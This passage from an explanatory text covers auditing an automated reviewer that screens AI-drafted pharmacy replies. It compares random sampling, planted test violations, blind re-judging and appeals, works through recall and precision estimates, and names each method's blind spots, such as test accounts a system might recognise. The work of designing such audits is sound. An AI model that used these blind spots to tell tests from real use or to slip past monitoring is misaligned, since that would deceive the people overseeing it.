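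Ananny and Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that being able to see inside a system is different from understanding it or being able to hold anyone responsible. The European moderation database is a fairly good example, because it doesn't let researchers check whether the decisions were right.

These objections are strongest against audits that check only procedure or publish records without the content needed to judge them. They are weaker against an audit in which pharmacists read a random sample of outputs, because they examine the work directly. Anything vague or mistaken in the constitution will still affect their judgments.

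*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and co-authors, defends a narrower goal called procedural regularity, which means that the operator fixed its rules in advance and applied the same rules to everyone. Cryptographic methods can help demonstrate this without revealing the rules. At the pharmacy, procedural regularity would rule out a secret exception for a favoured customer or a rule rewritten after a complaint. It would not protect a parent from a bad rule, or from a reviewer who misapplied the rule to everyone in the same way.

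Procedural checks matter more than Power's argument suggests, because estimates of quality depend on them. A random sample from a log with missing entries is not a random sample of the replies customers received. If a software fault erased the records of 500 unusually bad replies, reweighting the remaining records would not reveal the problem. Even when the procedural checks pass, an auditor still has to assess the quality of the replies.

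### Tests that measure quality

Some tests give direct evidence about whether verdicts are right. Each has a different blind spot, so an operator learns most by running several.

| Test | What it can estimate | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples of unreviewed outputs | Violations the trigger missed | Rare violations, unless the sample is very large |
| Planted violations | Recall of the trigger, the reviewer or the auditor | Kinds of violation nobody thought to plant |
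| Blind re-judging | Precision, wrong passes and agreement between judges | Errors the judges share, and faults in the constitution |
| Appeals | Individual mistakes that a customer noticed | Wrong passes that looked acceptable to the customer |

The operator plants violations by writing drafts with known faults and feeding them into the live system through test accounts, so that no customer receives them. Suppose the pharmacy plants 300, the trigger escalates 240, and the reviewer catches 216 of those. Estimated recall is 216/300, or 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 77%. An estimate based on a random sample of 10,000 unreviewed outputs, two of them violations, would have a far wider interval, from about 48% to 87%.

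The estimate from planted drafts is precise, but it may be wrong if those drafts differ from real violations. If most of them contain "ml", the unit rule will catch nearly all of them and the estimate will be too high. The planted drafts should also include doses in teaspoons, replies that approve an amount suggested by the parent, and copies of violations found in random samples. The trigger and reviewer must not be able to recognise the test accounts.

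The same method can test the auditors. If the chain adds 100 known violations to the pharmacists' queue and they find 80, it can divide the number of violations they find elsewhere by 0.8 to correct for misses, provided that the real violations are about as hard to spot. The chain can also add drafts known to be acceptable to measure how often the pharmacists raise false alarms.

In blind re-judging, pharmacists receive past cases without the verdict, score or rationale, and in an order unrelated to them. A random sample of 400 of the 1,212 flagged outputs would be enough to estimate precision to within about five percentage points. Two pharmacists should judge each case separately, and a third can settle disagreements. The chain should also keep the first two judgements, because a principle that pharmacists repeatedly disagree about probably needs rewriting.

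Like user reports, appeals can add information that the log lacks, but they rarely reveal wrong passes. Suppose 60 customers appeal flags and pharmacists reverse 45 of them. The reversal rate is 75%, even though only 41% of all flags are wrong, because people appeal mostly when they have good grounds.

A low reversal rate is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer may be very accurate or the pharmacists who hear the appeals may be approving whatever it decided. The chain can test the pharmacists by planting verdicts it knows to be wrong among the appeals and counting how many they reverse.
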